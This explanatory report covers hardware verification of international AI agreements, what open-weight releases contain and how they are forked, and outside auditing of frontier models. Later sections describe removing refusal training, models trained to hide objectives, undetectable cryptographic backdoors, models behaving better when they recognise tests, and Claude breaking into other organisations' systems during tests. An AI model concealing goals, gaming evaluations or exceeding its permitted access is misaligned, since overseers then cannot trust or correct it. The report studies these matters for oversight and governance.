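- No single state could change the rules if several had to sign.
- The system that destroys a chip after tampering would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.
- States could also use the devices only to verify claims, with no power to block anything.

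Offline licensing also differs from the Clipper Chip in what a thief could do with a stolen key. Someone who stole the regulator's licence key could keep unlicensed chips running but could not turn other people's chips off. A cyberattack that stopped the regulator from issuing licences would be more dangerous, because chips everywhere would halt as their licences ran out. Longer licences would leave more time for repairs but slow enforcement. Theft of the keys for signing updates would be more dangerous still, because a thief with enough of them could install any rule.

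These answers apply to a device that rival states design and control together. They would do little to reassure China about an American company's chip with closed firmware. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political and doubts that better engineering can remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent, but it cannot switch off their reactors.

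### When rivals would keep an agreement

Two states could agree to use chips that enforce shared rules, or chips that only report what they do. Aarne and Petrie think reporting alone would probably be more stable, because a state that caught the other cheating could abandon the limits at once. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly unlocked its own chips could get ahead while its rival was still looking for a way to do the same.

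They use a simple model to estimate when cheating would pay. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race be worth *W*. Let *c* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *p* the chance that the first state to cheat wins if it does not. The agreement holds if

*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement (*W* = 1.5) and the risk of catastrophe is 10% (*c* = 10%), cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection keeps that chance (*p*) low, because the cheat has less time to build a lead. But if winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold falls to 56%. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state might well prefer defeat to destruction, which would make cheating more tempting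 than it is in the model.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, examines how states could detect cheating without exposing their models and data. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each state had described its declared work accurately and that the work obeyed the rules. They would also have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

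The paper proposes six largely independent layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The table lists what each layer would require. The time for the first comes from an estimate that Ansari cites, and the time for the second from Petrie and Aarne.

| Layer | What it could reveal | What a state would have to allow | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
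| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Examination of its chips, and replacement of insecure ones | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years for the new chips to spread |
| Taps on network cables, including flexHEGs | Differences between the data passing among chips and the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted, inside its data centres | 2–4 years if they fit existing servers |
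| Power meters and other sensors | Computing capacity that the declared work does not explain | Sensors in its data centres, and reruns of its work on a cluster that both sides guard | New sensors and secure clusters, plus unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Confidential reporting and protection from punishment | Little |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Access to its staff | Little |
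| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases or plans | Nothing | Agencies already do this work |

The last three layers could start soonest, but nobody can say how well they would work. A government running a secret project can choose a small, loyal staff. The three technical layers could give more precise evidence, but according to the paper, states will probably be able to get round them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

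Power meters would make compute accounting harder to cheat by giving inspectors their own rough estimate of how much computing a building did. Reruns on the guarded cluster would then check samples of the declared work.

Ansari argues that hardware used to enforce rules on a state doesn't need to be impossible to break, as long as breaking it leaves evidence. A well-equipped laboratory can open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands without inspectors noticing would be much harder. The greater danger is a back door that a state adds at the factory, since every chip from the production line would contain it.

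### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can find hidden chips more easily if they know how many exist. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips finer than 14 nm, according to Ansari. An international body could monitor these factories, register every advanced chip they produced, and compare the register with what inspectors find in data centres. Large hidden data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance.

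A register that starts now would miss chips that factories have already sold. Some registered chips will also disappear for innocent reasons, so a cheating state could claim that a shipment was lost and install the chips in a secret building. If the chips need operating licences, the other states can insist that nobody issue any for the missing ones, but they would still have to confirm that nobody had secretly issued one. One solution is to keep each signing key inside a tamper-resistant device that records every licence it signs.

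Cheats may not always need a large building to train a model. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the method can train models as large as those. If it can, inspectors will have to look for many small sites and depend more on the chip register and on informers. China's efforts to build its own chip industry could also give inspectors more factories to watch, and the most useful verification hardware is still years away.

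### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China had begun to discuss AI by late 2026, but their reported agreements were short and general. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

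The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The reported terms don't provide for inspections, a register of chips or monitoring devices. The incident channel would let one government tell the other about an accident, but it wouldn't give the other a way to check whether the account was true.

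The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to verify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a guarantee processor inside a drone could one day show what limits are built into the drone's software. It calls the idea speculative, partly because an army could replace the chip once a war began.

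## Open models: what must be released to inspect, modify or rebuild one

Rival states need seals, signatures and inspectors because each keeps its models secret. Publishing a model removes much of that need, since anyone can then hash the file, test it and run it on their own machines. But companies call very different releases "open", and many publish little more than the weights. The weights are enough to use and change a model, but finding out why it behaves as it does or building another like it requires more.

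### What a release can contain

Two standards list what an open release should include. One is the Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. A system either passes or fails. To pass, anyone must be allowed to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must supply the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

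*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) proposes three grades of openness. Class III, the lowest, covers the model and some basic documents. Class II adds the training and testing code, and Class I adds the training data and the checkpoints saved during training.

| Part of the release | What it lets other people do | Lowest class that requires it | Open Source AI Definition |
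|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights and model architecture | Run, test, examine and retrain the model | III | Required |
| Description of the training data | Judge roughly what the model learned from | III (a summary) | Required in detail |
| Inference code | Run the model as its developer did | II | Required |
| Training code | Study the method and use it on other data | II | Required |
| Evaluation code | Repeat the developer's tests | II | Required |
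| Code that filtered the data | Apply the same filters to other data | I | Required |
| Training data | Search it for private, copyrighted or poisoned text, and rebuild the model | I | Required only if the developer may share it |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Rerun parts of the training and see when a behaviour appeared | I | Optional |
| Open licence | Do these things legally | III | Required |

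Weights are as unreadable as a binary, but developers can change them without the original training data. They do this by fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on a small set of new examples. Most forks of AI models start this way.

Even when a model's files are public, its licence can forbid much of what they make possible. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had no licence. They also point out that the usual open-source licences cover software, while weights are data. A developer might use this gap to demand royalties once a model had become popular, and as of 2024 no court had settled whether it could.

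### Must the training data be public?

The definition's treatment of data caused a bitter argument. It lets a developer keep some training data private if the developer describes the data in detail. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a medical model. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but it can describe them well enough for another hospital to assemble a similar set from its own. Copyright also limits what developers can release. All Things Open notes that exceptions in European law let developers train on copyrighted text but not redistribute it. The Open Source Initiative argues that if the definition required all the data, open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche while closed developers trained on whatever the law allowed.

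Many free-software campaigners were unconvinced by the new definition. Kuhn's *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) said the official meaning of "open source" now differed significantly from what most software-freedom advocates believe. Kuhn's organisation, the Software Freedom Conservancy, also thought the Open Source Initiative had acted too soon and should have issued recommendations. The original definition for software came out in 1999, at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the new definition as a starting point but called its rules on data contentious.

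The two sides are partly talking about different freedoms. The volunteers who helped draft the definition asked what people need in order to modify a model, and concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more than the data. They were probably right, because developers routinely fine-tune models without seeing the training data.

The definition is a reasonable standard for forking a model but a weak one for auditing it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple back door in models of up to 13 billion weights. Even a thorough description of billions of training documents would not reveal those 250. An auditor also couldn't tell from a description whether the questions in a particular test were in the training data.

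The leading open-weight models don't meet even the weaker standard. When volunteers tested the definition in 2024, five models or model families passed, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia from EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-2 failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

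### Documented models and weights-only models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models. Outsiders can search the trillions of words a model learned from for passages that match a sentence it has written. Anyone with enough AI chips can also check the training by rerunning parts of it, which would require the developer's agreement if the model were closed.

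In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights that was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Mozilla cites it as an example of a public consortium publishing a model's weights, data and training code in full.

DeepSeek released far less with R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. It published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and a paper outlining its method, but not the training data or training code. R1 often refused to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the official position. If OLMo behaved like this, a researcher could search its training data for the examples that taught it to, but with R1 she could only guess at the cause from its answers and weights.

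### How Perplexity forked R1

Developers could still change R1's behaviour without the missing data. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a modified version called R1 1776. According to eWeek, Perplexity had decided it could not use R1's reasoning abilities without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship.

*R1 1776*, an entry in the AI product directory There's AI For That, summarises how Perplexity retrained R1 on censored topics. Perplexity identified about 300 such topics and collected some 40,000 user prompts about them in several languages. It then gathered good answers, with the reasoning behind them, and trained R1 to imitate them.

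The computing was probably cheap. R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through all 40,000 would take

6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (80 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

Epoch AI estimates that a later version of R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, over 200,000 times as many. Even if Perplexity made three passes over its data with very inefficient software, its retraining might have needed only a few hundred hours of accelerator time, worth perhaps $2,000. Choosing the topics and obtaining trustworthy answers must have cost far more.

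To test R1 1776, Perplexity put together more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects. Human reviewers and other language models judged how often the model dodged a question or gave a sanitised reply. In *R1 1776*, the description published with the weights, Perplexity calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and says it kept its reasoning abilities.

That is a stronger claim than the test can support. Perplexity chose the topics, wrote the training examples and ran the evaluation, so a subject it left off its list could easily have been missed in training and evaluation too. The test also looked for evasion, which is easier to recognise than a slanted choice of facts. A group including David Bau of Northeastern University later searched a smaller version of the fork, with 70 billion weights, for forbidden topics. The model answered freely at full precision, but some refusals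 in line with Chinese government positions returned in a quantized copy. The retraining had apparently suppressed part of the censorship without removing it.

### Running a large model, and rebuilding one

R1's permissive licence made Perplexity's fork legally simple, but other developers set their own terms. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, its first open-weight language model, released on 1 December 2026. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. The smallest download is 626 gigabytes and the largest 2.22 terabytes. A server with eight H100 accelerators has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so loading even the smallest version would leave almost no memory for running it. Retraining all the weights takes several times as much memory as running the model. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*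 (2026) quotes a report that Ergo works with the usual open-source serving programs but may be awkward to run on other chips at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own.

Rebuilding a leading model from scratch is a much bigger job. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost $100 million and took 31 million accelerator-hours. By the same rule of thumb, it required about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The table scales the cost and accelerator-hours to Epoch AI's estimates for three other models.

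| Model | Training operations | H100-hours | Cost | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5 million | $16 million | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (closed, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 56 million | $180 million | 8 months |
| Grok 4 (closed, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 425 million | $1.4 billion | Nearly 5 years |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and newer accelerators would do the work faster. The best models of late 2026 may have needed more computation than any of these models.

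The costs cover only a final training run that goes well. Training the largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly more than Kimi K2.5, yet it is much weaker. The difference lies largely in the choice of data, the later stages of training and the results of many failed experiments, which companies rarely publish. A rebuilder with plenty of money would still have to rediscover much of this, so for most purposes it makes more sense to start from somebody else's weights.

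### How far behind the open models are

A fork's usefulness depends on the model it starts from, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap by finding the first publicly available closed model to match an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months using a different index.

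This method shows the age of the closed model that open models have matched, but it can't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals, including Large 4 from the French company Mistral. The table shows the scores from four of the tests, all run by Amazon.

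| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mistral Large 4 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public programming test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private programming test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Kimi beat every closed model on the public programming test, but on the private test of very long tasks, the best closed model scored more than three times as high as any open one. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Moonshot may have tuned its model to public tests, or Amazon's tasks may have suited Amazon's model. Either way, a customer who wants an agent to work alone for many hours gives up more by choosing an open model than a gap of three to six months suggests.

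### Safeguards that users can remove

Perplexity's method of removing political refusals works just as well on refusals to help with crime. Developers teach both kinds of refusal by training on examples, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that someone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. The developer cannot then ban that user or recall the copies.

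Some open models hardly need altering before they can be misused. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a similar evaluation, which found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind the leading models in ability but much further behind in safety.

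A developer can make a model more resistant to being taught dangerous material by leaving that material out of its original training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out text that could help someone make biological weapons, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

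The filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, so an attacker with the right documents, or a search tool that finds them, could get round the filter. Anyone with enough data and computing power could also try to get round it by training the models for longer. Filtering seems less promising against cyberattacks, because the skills needed to find and exploit a flaw overlap so much with ordinary programming.

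Researchers have since tried to avoid the need for perfect filtering, which is difficult with trillions of tokens. In December 2025, a group in Anthropic's fellowship programme described a way to direct what a model learns about a dangerous subject into a separate group of weights, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did after an ordinary method of making a model forget. But the models they tested were tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method protects a leading model.

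### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. OpenAI applied this test to gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting version was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and only slightly better at biology than existing open models.

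The argument weakens when developers apply it repeatedly, because each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the last one while the total risk keeps growing. Cyber capabilities have risen in this way. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap had stayed about the same while the models anyone could download had become much more capable.

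Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that they were not causing the predicted cyber disaster. By his account, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, a closed model that some people had described as a cyber weapon, and more than a month later there was little public sign of harm. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits to being nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack. His evidence covers a few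 weeks, too short a time to settle the matter, especially as victims often discover intrusions late.

### Concentration of power

The other main argument for open weights is that keeping strong models closed would leave a few companies in control of them. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop diseases with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. None of them could have rented what they needed from a large AI company. AISI adds that customers who run a model themselves can keep their data private.

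These examples support releasing many models, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones. A crop-disease model poses no risk of cyberattacks, so a rule that covered only models with serious offensive abilities would not affect the farmers. It would more seriously affect a government or large company that wants to match its rivals without depending on a foreign supplier, because the strongest general models are also the most useful to attackers.

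Open weights also spread power unevenly, because few organisations own the equipment to run Ergo, let alone retrain it. Those that do can keep their copy, but they depend on a handful of companies for the next version, and any of those companies could stop releasing weights. Meta had released the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. By December, Amazon's comparison included an open-weight version of Muse Spark.

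## What outside auditors can find, and with what access

Most of the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private, so outsiders can examine those models only as far as the companies allow. Some auditors can only send questions to a model. Others work in a company's offices, read its internal documents and interview its staff.

### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows its terms from software testing. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also has the weights and can observe the activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model. The table divides these categories slightly further.

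| Access | What the auditor can do | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Ask test questions and look for prompts that get round the safeguards | Rare failures, and behaviour that the model hides when it recognises a test |
| Outputs with fuller controls | See the probability of each possible next word, switch off filters, write the start of the model's answer | Things the model has learned but doesn't express |
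| Weights and internal activity | Run automated attacks, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, look for the causes of an answer | Where a behaviour came from, and well-hidden back doors |
| Training data and code | Search for poisoned text or leaked test questions, and check the training method | Other models, and how the company uses this one |
| Internal documents and staff | Check whether the company follows its own rules, and learn about incidents and unreleased models | Whatever the company manages to conceal |

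Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit requires more than a model's outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. If she sends a million typical prompts and gets no harmful answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. For a service that handles a billion requests a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures daily. This estimate also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't send typical prompts.

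Access to the weights makes the search for unusual prompts much faster. Suppose an auditor wants a string of 20 tokens that makes the model comply when she adds it to a dangerous request. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are a million ways to replace one token in the string. If she can see only the model's outputs, she has to try them one by one. With the weights, she can compute a gradient, which estimates in roughly one run how much each replacement would help, and then test the few hundred that look most promising.

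Outputs also don't show which part of a service produced them. If a chatbot won't explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without correcting the underlying flaw.

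A model may behave better when it recognises a test. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that this may be more common than the company believes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. To run that experiment, an auditor must be able to change a model's internal signals, not only see its outputs.

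*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets, and gives evidence about the actual system. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, because a company can give auditors one version and customers another. Its position is still close to that of Casper and colleagues, who accept that black-box tests are useful and mainly ask, in practical terms, that every audit report state what access the auditors had.

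### A model with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published an experiment on how well auditors can find something a model has learned to hide. It was based on a common training method in which a second model, called a reward model, scores the main model's answers, and the main model learns to write high-scoring answers. Reward models have quirks, and the main model can learn to exploit those quirks instead of giving better answers.

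The researchers invented 52 such quirks. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained a version of Claude on made-up documents that described the quirks as real, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the rest, which it had only read about, so it had apparently acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit this aim when asked.

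Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They didn't know its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

The successful teams combined several kinds of evidence. In conversation with the model, they noticed odd habits such as the chocolate. They also used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into many features, some of which match recognisable ideas. Some of these features pointed to reward models and their flaws. The teams also searched the training data and found the made-up documents, which described the quirks in plain English.

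Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The training data was also unusually helpful because the documents spelled out the bad objective, and a model that picked one up by accident would probably not have learned it from such text. The experiment shows that auditors with deep access can succeed, but it is weak evidence of how often they would.

The researchers later tried eight techniques themselves, already knowing the answer. One technique, which didn't require access to the weights, was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model had learned to keep its secret when it played the assistant, but it revealed the quirks when it wrote as the user. Ordinary chat services don't allow this, though a developer could easily let an auditor do it. The fourth team might have done much better with this option.

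### Auditing by AI agents

Human teams are slow and expensive, so researchers have built AI agents to do the same work. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its agents had found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings from many attempts raised the success rate to 42%.

An AI investigator tested on only one model could succeed or fail by luck. In 2026, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. All the models had been trained not to disclose their behaviour. The researchers gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour.

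The investigator did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. White-box tools, which examine the models' internal workings, sometimes helped. Several tools that had worked well when tested alone didn't help the investigator, which may have failed to use them at the right time or misread their results. A human specialist might do better, so this is weak evidence against giving auditors the weights, but it does suggest that auditors gain little from that access unless they have the skill to use it.

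The training method also made a large difference. Behaviours taught through made-up documents, as in the 2025 experiment, were easier to find than behaviours taught through examples. Training models more thoroughly not to confess made the auditor's job even harder.

### Back doors that no auditor can find

Some flaws are beyond any practical audit of the finished model. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant certain back doors that no one can feasibly detect, even with the weights.

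The simpler construction uses digital signatures. In a model that approves or refuses loans, for example, the trainer adds a check that reverses the decision if the last few digits of the applicant's figures form a valid signature on the rest of the application. Only someone with the trainer's private key can write such an application. An auditor who sees only outputs can't find any application on which the altered model differs from the unaltered one, unless she can forge signatures. If she also has the weights, she might notice the part that checks signatures.

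The other construction hides the back door from her too. It applies to a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Each unit in that layer computes

cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

where *x* is the input, *g* is a list of random numbers and *b* is another random number. The trainer picks a secret pattern *s*, and chooses every *g* so that *g* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *s* to an input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

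cos(2π(*g* · (*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

If the network decides by the sign of a weighted sum of these values, the decision flips. The auditor sees a layer of numbers that look random. Even with the training data, she could tell them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and have used as the basis for new encryption schemes.

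The proof depends on that belief about cryptography and covers a much simpler kind of network than a language model. In 2024, however, Andis Draguns and colleagues built back doors into language models using cryptographic circuits. An auditor with the weights could not find an input that triggers such a back door, but she might still notice the unusual circuit.

The trainer also needs to control the random numbers. If the developer must commit to a random seed before training, as in the scheme by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, an auditor can regenerate the first layer from the seed and compare it with the model's. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 that, for some kinds of model, a user can neutralise a back door without finding out whether there was one.

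Auditing can still work, because the theorem concerns back doors that leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. The model in Marks's experiment pursued its objective in everyday conversations, so it left evidence. But an auditor who distrusts the people who trained a model can't clear it from the weights alone, and also needs records of the training.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can have all this access without the public getting any of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Readers would know from an audit's level how much it could have found. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels are based on the assumption that large investments are made soon after January 2026.

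| Level | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months of querying several versions, with filters on and off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months, with some internal access, logs, samples of training data and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
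| AAL-3 | Several years, with the weights of every model and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Tampered chips or monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

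The paper recommends AAL-1 for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. Its date for AAL-4 looks optimistic because that level relies on signed reports from chips, which a chip's owner can forge using attacks such as TEE.fail. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out this kind of assessment, so they know the work well but would benefit from more demand for it.

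Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic reported in August. The company began using filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor who tested only the public service during those eleven months could have found the filters working and missed the gap.

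### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most detailed public record of outside access comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. METR was once wary of the word "audit", and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Some of METR's work is close to AAL-1. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mostly with the kind of access customers have. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. The tasks were not hard enough to show the model's limits, so METR also relied on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

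METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, written answers and staff interviews. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received five passages withheld from the public and answers to more than two dozen questions.

These reviews can challenge the company's conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

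The August 2026 report made a longer argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It claimed, among other things, that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as low, up from "very low" in February.

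Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which gave them less information than METR had in 2025, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

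The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake will matter more with each new model, because the limits of models' abilities will provide less reassurance as they become more capable.

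Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems before the auditors read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three in which it broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a fourth break-in in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using simple searches for web addresses and similar signs to pick out 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found no further cases as serious as those four. The search was thorough, but outsiders have good reason to check a sample because Claude was reviewing evidence about Claude.

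### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that none of their conclusions changed during the company's checks. But even an unused veto does harm, because readers cannot know whether the company blocked other reviews.

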